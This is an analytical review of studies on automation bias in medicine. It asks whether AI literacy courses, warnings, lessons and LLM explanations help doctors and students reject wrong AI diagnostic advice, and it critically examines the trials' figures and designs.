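Doctors gained about 28 points in the trial with a course and 2 points in the trial without one. The difference fits the suggestion that training increases the benefits, but it may have other causes, because the trials differed in much more than the course. Cusacovich and colleagues, discussing earlier trials, also suggest that the benefits may be stronger when doctors have AI literacy training.

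| | Goh and colleagues | Companion trial in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50, in the United States | 58, in Pakistan |
| Required AI course | None | 20 hours, for both groups |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Score of the model alone | 92% (median) | about 83% |

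Doctors who had an LLM scored about the same in the two trials, at 76% in the United States and 71% in Pakistan. The trials differed mainly in the scores of doctors without one, which were 74% in the United States and 43% in Pakistan. The Pakistani doctors in that group had taken the course too, so a lack of AI training can't explain their low scores. They may have had less clinical experience or found the cases harder, or the graders may have been stricter. Whatever the reason, a model that scores above 80% can raise a score of 43% far more than a score of 74%.

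A course could affect the benefit only by changing how doctors use the model. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained doctors from the same population, using the same model on the same cases. Neither trial did this, but Goh and colleagues came closest by comparing doctors with different levels of LLM experience. Doctors who used LLMs more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 (−7 to 16), and the others lost half a point (−8 to 7). The intervals overlap substantially, and frequent use doesn't necessarily teach a doctor where the model fails.

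A better argument for the course is that doctors in Pakistan made up more of the gap between their own scores and the model's. GPT-4o alone scored about 40 points more than doctors without it, and doctors who used it gained about 29 of those points. In the United States, GPT-4 alone led by 18 points, and doctors who used it gained only 2. Perhaps the course taught the Pakistani doctors to use the model well. But they could also have closed most of the gap by deferring to it, because anyone who copied every answer from GPT-4o would have scored about 83%.

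Doctors would be better protected from wrong AI advice if the training helped them tell good advice from bad, but not if they were simply deferring to the AI. These explanations are hard to distinguish in a trial with a good model and no planted errors. The planted-error trial exposed similarly trained doctors to wrong advice, and their scores fell sharply. The two trials suggest that doctors with this training rely on GPT-4o a good deal, so their performance depends on whether its advice is right. The trials don't show whether the course made doctors more selective about when to rely on it.

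The planted-error trial had no group without AI, and the companion trial's group is not a reliable substitute. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% in the planted-error trial, so a 28-point loss would leave those with wrong advice at about 57% on the altered cases. Trained doctors without AI averaged 42.6% in the companion trial. Comparing these figures would suggest that wrong advice was better than none, which is hard to believe. The trials more likely differed in their cases or scoring, which is another reason not to estimate the effect of training by combining results from separate trials.

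### The comparison that is still missing

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to AI literacy training or no training and then given both groups wrong advice. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only the planted-error trial on whether training protects doctors. The search could have missed something because Sánchez worked alone, chose studies selectively and excluded preprints as evidence. Sánchez also described the trial by Goh and colleagues as the only randomised one on open-ended diagnostic reasoning, leaving out the companion trial from Pakistan.

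Other recent work points to the same gap. *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, a French survey of health professionals and students, called for studies of how training affects people's ability to match their trust in an AI to its reliability. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* evaluated an intervention with practising GPs and internists, but only with a before-and-after design.

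Studies of other clinicians can't replace the missing comparison group of untrained doctors. Ashoo cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. That result can't be compared directly with the performance of the trained doctors in Pakistan, because spotting false statements in a text is a different task from diagnosing a patient with optional advice, and the clinicians differed too.

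The missing trial would not have to be very large if the course had a substantial effect. Suppose each doctor sees three wrong recommendations, and the course reduces the loss on those cases from 42 points to 28. The published results imply that scores on such cases have a standard deviation of about 35 points, if the unaltered cases went equally well in both groups. A standard formula then gives the number of doctors needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

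doctors per group ≈ 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)² ÷ number of cases

These numbers give 2 × (2.8 × 35 ÷ 14)² ÷ 3, or about 33 doctors in each group. The trial would probably need more, because some doctors are likely to be consistently better than others, and it would need about four times as many to detect an effect half as large. But 66 doctors in total is only slightly more than the 60 who joined the companion trial.

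Every doctor could still take the course if researchers tested half of them after it and the other half before it. Qazi's group already had a 20-hour course, a set of vignettes and a method of planting errors, which is most of what such a trial would need.

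## Do warnings and short lessons change how students treat AI advice?

The study of the 20-hour course for doctors in Pakistan had no untrained comparison group, but several studies of students and the general public did. Their lessons were much shorter, ranging from one sentence on a screen to a two-hour workshop.

Warnings alone made little difference in the two experiments described below. Some lessons changed people's behavior, but few of the studies tested whether people rejected more wrong advice. In one that did, which used answers from ChatGPT, the lesson mainly led students to reject more correct answers.

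### A warning beside the advice

ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three vignettes, all written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each. The student then saw an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch to it. The researchers randomly assigned students to see this advice with or without the warning.

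Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 means no difference. The weight of advice averaged 0.15, about half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice.

Kıyak and colleagues explain this with the idea of a credibility threshold. People follow an adviser more when they find the adviser credible, so a warning should work by lowering credibility. But if students already find ChatGPT barely credible, they hardly use its advice, and a warning can't reduce that use much further. On this view, the same one-sentence warning might still affect people who trust ChatGPT more.

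The low weight of advice supports this idea less than it appears to. Students chose between two diagnoses, so they could only keep their answer (0) or switch (1), and the average weight is the share of answers that changed. The published standard deviation of 0.36 is what a yes-or-no measure with this average would give. In studies where the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way toward the advice, so 0.30 is a doubtful benchmark. The students may also have seen the warning so often that they no longer noticed it. An experiment could separate these explanations by attaching the same warning to an adviser students trust.

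In this trial, the warning could have halved or doubled the share of students who switched their diagnosis. If 15.3% of students switch without a warning, odds ratios of 0.46 and 2.59 correspond to about 8% and 32% switching with one. The warning may also have prompted some thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059).

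A bigger limitation for studying automation bias is that the advice was never clearly wrong. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so neither switching nor refusing to switch was an obvious mistake. The trial measured how willing students were to take advice. Even if a warning had stopped all switching, that would not have shown that students could recognise bad advice.

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) used advice that was clearly right or wrong, though the task wasn't medical. Their 131 participants sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real photographs. They worked alone at first, then in a later session received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. About 80% of the suggestions were right. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check each suggestion, and gave the others neutral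 instructions.

When a wrong suggestion contradicted their first answer, the sceptical group switched to it 34.3% of the time and the other group 34.8%. For right suggestions, the figures were 74.4% and 74.0%. In an analysis that adjusted for how well each person did alone, the sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice. It also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Only one of the four versions of the experiment showed the expected benefit.

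Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once, at the start. They cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout reduced overreliance, and they suggest repetition may matter. That is possible, although Kıyak and colleagues displayed their warning with the advice and still found no effect.

### Medical students with and without a lecture

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which second-year medical students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then worked through a case, ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

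Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. Overall accuracy rose, and students who had done badly on their own gained the most. Some of that gain might have come without the chatbot, since students with poor first rankings had the most room to improve and everyone had a second chance to think.

Students whose accuracy changed, whether it rose or fell, rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, which would be consistent with automation bias. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot should call it influential whether the change was good or bad. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to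 ask them whether the AI had helped, or how confident they were in each change.

Some of the 26 students got worse after a lecture on AI's limits, but every student heard the lecture, so its effect is unknown. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such teaching with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion, but their exercise did not compare this combination with anything else.

A survey at Imperial College London gives some idea of how well medical students judge an LLM's answers when researchers haven't first taught them about AI. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) showed final-year students ten exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Five answers were right and five were wrong. During a revision lecture in January 2024, 148 consenting students judged whether each answer was correct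 and gave their reasons.

On the median question, 61% of students judged the answer correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The figure fell to 56% when the researchers counted only students who gave a sound reason. (A guesser would do worse than 50% on that stricter measure, because a guess comes with no sound reason.)

Students judged wrong answers more accurately than right ones, a difference the median doesn't show. Averaged over the five questions of each kind, 71% of students recognised that a wrong answer was wrong, but only 57% recognised that a right answer was right. They rejected right answers more often (43%) than they accepted wrong ones (29%), so underreliance was the more common mistake here too. These averages are rough because response rates ranged from 59% of students on one question to nearly all of them on another, and those who kept going may have been the more confident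 ones.

Waldock and colleagues also asked students which teaching had helped. Students mostly credited pathology and case-based sessions, and only 5% knew of "clinical prompt engineering", which means wording instructions to get clinically useful answers from an LLM. It makes sense that medical knowledge helps people catch medical errors, but a survey of what students found helpful can't show how much any course contributed.

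*Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026) later cited this survey for the claim that students need specific training to evaluate LLM output and that "even with such training" they identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy. But Waldock and colleagues gave no such training and did not compare trained and untrained groups. The 56% also includes students' judgments of GPT-3.5's right answers, not just its errors. Readers who see the figure only in the later article could easily take it as evidence that AI literacy training fails.

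### Lessons tested against a comparison group

The most direct test of a short lesson on ChatGPT's limits comes from Estonia. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned final-year high school students to read one of two texts. The short text introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer one also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. Students spent about four minutes on average on the longer text and one minute on the short one.

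The 36 students in the analysis then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers contained errors that careful reading should have revealed. For each puzzle, a student could accept ChatGPT's answer or reject it and choose from four others. Students who rejected ChatGPT's answer could not return to it, even if it was right.

Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the comparison group. They also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%. Only the difference in rejecting right answers was statistically significant. If both differences are taken at face value, the text reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points but increased rejection of right ones by 18, so it would have improved students' choices overall only if ChatGPT were wrong more than about 70% of the time.

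With so few students, neither figure is precise. The published averages imply 95% confidence intervals of about 27 points fewer to 13 points more for wrong answers accepted, and about 2 to 33 points more for right answers rejected. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply made students distrust ChatGPT, because they should then have rejected more wrong answers too. But an 18-point fall in wrong answers accepted is well within the first interval, so general distrust remains a plausible explanation.

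The researchers also excluded five students who read the longer text in less than 30 seconds, but seem to have applied no such rule to the short text. Removing hasty readers from only one group could have biased the comparison, although both groups spent about the same time deciding whether to accept ChatGPT's answers.

Earlier experiments with other AI systems had more encouraging results. Puppart and Aru cite one in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and another in which a short text reduced overreliance by warning people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data. People could learn from the second text when to be careful, but a general statement that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't help them decide which of eight answers to reject.

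*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also found that a five-minute video changed behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned American adults to watch a video presenting LLMs as machines, as tools or as companions, or to watch no video. In the second of two experiments, the 604 participants also used an LLM's answers to look up facts. Those who had seen LLMs presented as machines were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

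That habit is useful, but it helps only with errors that show in the text. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people more readily noticed whether an LLM's answer was consistent than whether it was correct. A doctor who rejects every self-contradictory answer could still accept a coherent explanation of the wrong diagnosis.

The longest of these lessons, a two-hour workshop, also had fairly clear effects on behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the workshop taught French pupils aged 13 to 15 how LLMs produce text and why they fail. The pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer and improving the prompt. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt.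 The researchers did not tell the pupils that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% for the other pupils. They accepted nearly as many of the complete ones (74%, against 79%), so they had not become suspicious of everything. When they used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

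This result is more promising than the Estonian one, and practice may be part of the reason, but the comparison between the groups is less reliable. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to their timetables instead of randomising pupils. Also, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, and those who took it may have been more diligent. Most of the measures concern how pupils questioned the chatbot, which is only part of what a doctor has to do after asking a complete question and getting a wrong answer.

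In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as an LLM going through the main stages of training. Players first pick the most likely next word in a text, then answer questions by imitating examples, and finally choose between two acceptable answers using a score that stands in for human preferences. The game also shows how LLMs can produce stereotypes, invented facts and emotional appeals. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI.

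Afterwards each participant talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, give money for no good cause, or choose a particular hotel. Nobody paid real money. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 points out of 70, compared with 51.4). Their odds of being persuaded were also 42% lower, although the 95% confidence interval only just excludes no effect (odds ratio 0.58, 0.34 to 0.99).

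The game therefore changed both how much people thought they knew and how they behaved. But persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that players may have become more resistant in general. They see some signs of finer judgement. For example, players who agreed to pay promised more to the charity, and less to the chatbot with no good cause, than comparable people in the video group. This is weak evidence because it covers only people the chatbot had persuaded. Resisting a sales pitch is also different from catching a factual error.

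### Knowing more, trusting less and rejecting wrong advice

Researchers have judged these lessons by whether students know more about AI, say they trust it less, or reject more of its wrong advice. People often confuse these outcomes, but a lesson can achieve the first two without anyone testing whether students reject more wrong advice.

*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 592 adults in Australia who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, others saw a set of images with the same messages, and the rest saw neither. On a five-point knowledge test, the animation group averaged 4.1, the images group 3.7 and the comparison group 3.1. Trust in ChatGPT, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.6, 2.8 and 3.2 respectively.

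People who saw either lesson were also less willing to ask ChatGPT riskier questions, such as what a blood test result meant, but just as willing to ask safer ones, such as what a blood test measures. This selective caution is more useful than general distrust. However, it concerns which questions to ask, and the participants never had to judge an answer. Ayre and colleagues also caution that intentions may not turn into behaviour.

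The table sets out what each of five lessons changed, compared with a group that did not get it.

| Lesson | Knowledge of AI | Stated trust in AI | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stay sceptical (Peters and Scharlau) | Not measured | No clear difference | No clear change with wrong advice; slightly less benefit from right advice |
| Four-minute text (Puppart and Aru) | Students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but not about its limits | Not measured | No clear change with wrong answers; more right answers rejected |
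| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | Not tested | Little sign of change | Fewer incomplete prompts accepted; more follow-up questions |
| Role-play of LLM training (Fan and colleagues) | Higher by participants' own rating | Fell about equally in both groups | Less persuasion, for good and bad causes |
| Animation or images (Ayre and colleagues) | Higher test scores | Lower | Not measured |

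Knowledge and trust mostly did not predict behaviour in these studies, so they are poor substitutes for measuring it. In the role-playing experiment, neither self-rated literacy nor trust predicted whether the chatbot persuaded someone. Among the French pupils, attitudes to AI, measured by questionnaire, had almost no correlation with scores on the science problems (r = 0.01). Self-ratings can still show what students find hard. *Adoption of artificial intelligence tools among pharmacy students in Syria* found that students rated AI tools as easy to learn but rated their own ability to judge the credibility of AI output below the middle of the scale. If a course raised that second rating, it might only have made students more confident, without improving their judgement.

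Peters and Scharlau did find that participants who said they trusted the AI less lost less accuracy when its advice was wrong (r = −0.39 between trust and the change in accuracy), but also gained less when it was right (r = 0.38). A lesson that only makes people more sceptical would probably have both effects.

Telling good AI advice from bad helps only if people act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of "appropriate reliance" that requires both, since a student may sense that an answer is wrong and accept it anyway. Clerc and colleagues suspect that their workshop mainly helped pupils act on what they noticed. Pupils who attended were not reliably better at telling good prompts from incomplete ones, but those who could tell the difference seemed to make more use of it.

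Medical schools can start teaching these skills before better evidence is available. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) offers a framework and toolkit for teaching students to verify the individual claims in an LLM's answer.

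## Why might knowing that AI makes mistakes not be enough?

The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid made mistakes, and the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating an LLM's output, yet many of them still followed wrong advice. People can know that some answers are wrong without knowing which ones. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people find the wrong ones hard to spot, and more than one may be true.

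### Checking an answer takes medical knowledge

Someone who doesn't know the medicine has nothing to check an AI's answer against, however well they understand AI. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied people in roughly this position in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not yet begun their main clinical placements, to answer 25 exam questions with a correct AI-generated explanation, a misleading one or none. The students scored 21% with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones, according to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026).

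The students without explanations were probably close to guessing. Questions of this type usually have about five options, so a guesser would get roughly 20% right. A quarter of this group's wrong answers were also the option that the misleading explanations promoted, as would be expected if students picked at random among four wrong options.

Ignorance alone would not produce the other results, though, because a student who knows nothing should follow a correct explanation as readily as a misleading one. Students chose the promoted wrong answer about 64% of the time when given misleading explanations (this answer made up 70% of their errors), but chose the right answer only 23% of the time when given correct explanations. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more plainly to one option. The trial is good evidence that novices are easy to mislead, but weaker evidence for Teng and colleagues'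 conclusion that the harm from wrong explanations outweighs the benefit of right ones.

If medical knowledge protects people, those who have more of it should follow wrong advice less often. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked 210 nurses and doctors in Germany whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration (skin damage from moisture). Three of the AI's six suggestions were wrong. People with a wound care certificate agreed with 29% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 46% for people without one. After adjustment for profession, skill on earlier images and other factors, the gap was 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 19.6). This result fits the explanation well because the certificate covered wounds and not AI. But people chose whether to get certified, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

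In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap, but on much less data. They gave 21 clinicians real children's records, some with a program that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a decision. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had completed their training were right in four of six decisions (67%), while trainees were right in none of four.

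*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to compare experts with laypeople. It is a preprint of work that Nature Medicine published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions from photographs. The AI's advice was right about 80% of the time, and some participants also saw an LLM's explanation of it. Among laypeople who saw these explanations, right advice raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy.

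In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas non-experts may use the same explanation to form their opinion. That is plausible, but the doctors also had very little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by more than 11.5 points. Laypeople, who had an easier task, started at about 70%. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without any change in accuracy.

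Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. The students were about 7 percentage points more likely than the doctors (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13) to be "deferential", meaning they got cases right only when the AI did. However, this label partly measures lack of knowledge. Someone who gets 11.5% of cases right without AI would get both of any two cases wrong about 78% of the time, even if AI had no influence on their answers.

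Doctors' scores held steady in this study but fell sharply with wrong advice in the planted-error trial in Pakistan. Much of the difference may come from the tasks. The doctors in Pakistan worked on written cases and got about nine in ten diagnoses right when the advice had no errors, so bad advice could lower their scores far more. The researchers in that trial also designed the errors to be subtle, whereas the skin AI made its own mistakes.

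Another difference is that about half of the doctors in the skin study committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. When the advice came first and included an LLM's explanation, the share of doctors who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher, although each group had only about 20 doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, calls this a weak point in the "firewall" of expertise. Neither study shows that its doctors were better at catching errors than the other's.

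Medical knowledge probably helps people catch errors, but even very experienced radiologists missed some in the 2023 mammography experiment.

### A good explanation can support a wrong answer

Teachers often tell students to read an AI's reasoning before accepting its answer. This works only if wrong answers tend to come with worse reasoning. But an LLM can write a fluent medical argument for a right or a wrong answer, and a reader may take the quality of the argument as a sign that the answer is right.

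Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, express this idea as a formula. In their model, a good explanation inflates a reader's belief in the advice by a factor of

persuasiveness weight = exp(λ × q)

where q is the quality of the explanation and λ is how strongly that quality sways the reader. A reader with λ = 0 ignores how good the explanation sounds, so the weight is 1 and changes nothing. For other readers, the weight rises with q. If explanations of wrong answers are as good on average as explanations of right ones, the weight strengthens belief in both equally.

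To test the model, the researchers asked 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to choose a drug in each of 15 cases. Students first spread 100 percentage points across five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and revised their numbers. Half of the students also saw an explanation of the advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. They also made students more certain of their answers when the advice was wrong.

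Explanations still helped overall, by about 3.3 points, because most of the advice was right. On these figures, they would do net harm only if the AI were right less than about 44% of the time. Students who saw explanations revised their beliefs as if the AI were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. They trusted it too much in both cases, but less when it was wrong.

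Showing students the AI's uncertainty did not protect them from its mistakes. Some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without them. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanation resolves the doubt that the probabilities create.

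Their results also suggest that knowledge protects people less when they lack the confidence to act on it. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 12.4 points among students who had done well on an earlier test but were unsure of their answers. As with the skin doctors, the size of the drop depends partly on the starting point, since able students have more right answers to lose.

A radiology experiment gives some evidence that seeing an AI's reasoning can help people use its advice selectively. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible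 diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where there is a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation itself was correct.

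| GPT-4's output | Agreement when its diagnosis was right | Agreement when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept right answers.

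The formats also led GPT-4 to make different mistakes. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65% when only the first diagnosis on its list counted. Radiologists in the three groups saw different wrong answers, and some may have been more convincing than others. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, although few cases would have remained.

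None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluency. An explanation adds medical facts as well as polish, and either could persuade someone. A better test would give people the same argument in polished and awkward versions, for both right and wrong answers. If the polished version were no more persuasive, fluency would be a much less convincing explanation.

### Contrary evidence is easy to miss

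*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn from experience that an AI is unreliable. Practising doctors were asked to imagine treating an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with an unproven drug. Each doctor saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

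The classification was useless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 other doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the treated and untreated recovery rates as the correct rating.

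| | First experiment: the drug works | Second experiment: the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct effectiveness rating, both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The doctors followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and the labels still influenced their judgement after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also thought a drug that didn't work had a considerable effect.

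One reason may be that the doctors' choices shaped the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, a typical doctor treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover, but treated only 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and saw about eight recover. The recovery rate was the same, but the first group produced twice as many apparent successes. To discover that the drug did nothing, the doctor had to compare these patients with untreated ones, and only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients were untreated. Hospitals have the same problem if doctors always follow an AI's recommendation, because nobody then finds out what would have happened otherwise.

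These experiments don't show that doctors ignore evidence in general. The disease was fictitious, so the doctors had no prior knowledge of it, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the classification may have been reasonable. Nobody told the doctors that the AI might be wrong, so the experiments did not test whether a warning would have helped. The experiments also didn't compare the AI's labels with a human expert's. In the group's earlier experiments, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that weren't attributed to AI, so the problem may be with labels in general.

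In the Berlin simulation, a single wrong diagnosis made many people more careful, perhaps because the mistake was obvious. In the Spanish experiments, no single patient could prove the classification wrong. Medicine is often more like the Spanish experiments, since patients can recover despite the wrong treatment or get worse despite the right one.

### People may not notice the AI's influence

A doctor who believes a diagnosis was their own idea has no reason to apply what a course taught about checking AI. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) tried to measure this unawareness in 342 Chinese undergraduates, who were not medical students. They answered 24 questions involving logic, data or the credibility of claims. One group worked alone. A second group gave a first answer and then consulted ChatGPT (GPT-5.4). A third group did the same but also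 answered three questions about their reasons before finalising their answers.

Students who simply consulted ChatGPT accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, while those who also got the extra questions accepted 39.7%. Students also rated how much ChatGPT had influenced each answer. Among those who did not get the extra questions, these ratings were only weakly related to how often their final answers matched ChatGPT's recommendations (r = 0.24), and Ren concluded that these students tended to underestimate their reliance.

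The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. As in the Madrid trial, a matching answer doesn't prove reliance. Ren also converted ratings and matches to standard scores, which show how far each student is from the average. These scores can show that one student underestimates reliance more than another, but not that students as a whole underestimate it.

The published results are also inconsistent. According to the article, students without the extra questions matched ChatGPT's recommendation on 59% of questions, and ChatGPT was right on 66%. If they also accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, they could have answered at most about 51% of the questions correctly, yet the article reports 72.4%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or must measure something other than what the article describes. The idea is reasonable, but the experiment is therefore only weak evidence for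 it.

There is better evidence that people feel surer after reading AI advice, whether or not it helped them. Solan reports that in the trial with misleading explanations, average confidence on a three-point scale was 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. The clinicians who assessed children for autism were about as confident when the program was wrong as when it was right. If people use their confidence to decide when to check AI advice, they will check too little after a persuasive wrong answer.

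Asking people how far they trust an AI might help, if they have some basis for an answer. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested a step intended to adjust doctors' trust in an AI that gave them a list of possible diagnoses. The step did not improve the doctors' accuracy, and those who took it overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

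### Doubting everything means losing good advice

Clinicians who learn only that AI makes mistakes may simply trust it less, which can lead to wrong diagnoses when the AI is good. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees in South Korea diagnosed 100 images alone and then, three months later, with suggestions from an AI system. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's suggestion. In those cases, the final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when clinicians accepted the suggestion and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

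The contrast makes rejection look worse than it was. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, so most rejections were bound to be mistakes, and clinicians may well have rejected its advice more often on difficult images. A more useful comparison is between rejecting and accepting the AI's suggestion in the same cases. Clinicians rejected it 104 times and were right in 33 of those cases. The published counts imply that they would have been right in 64 to 69 of them if they had accepted it.

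The same counts make it possible to compare the clinicians' decisions with two simple rules.

| In the 499 disagreements | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first diagnosis | 41–46 (about 9%) |
| What the clinicians did | 412 (83%) |
| Always accept the AI's suggestion | 443–448 (about 89%) |

The clinicians here would have done very badly if they had rejected every AI suggestion, and better than they did if they had accepted every one. Yet they were fairly good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They accepted about 85% of the right ones and about 30% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of this ability) of roughly 1.6, compared with only about 0.4 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. Even people who are good at telling right advice from wrong can do worse than they would by accepting all of it, if the AI is far more accurate than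 they are.

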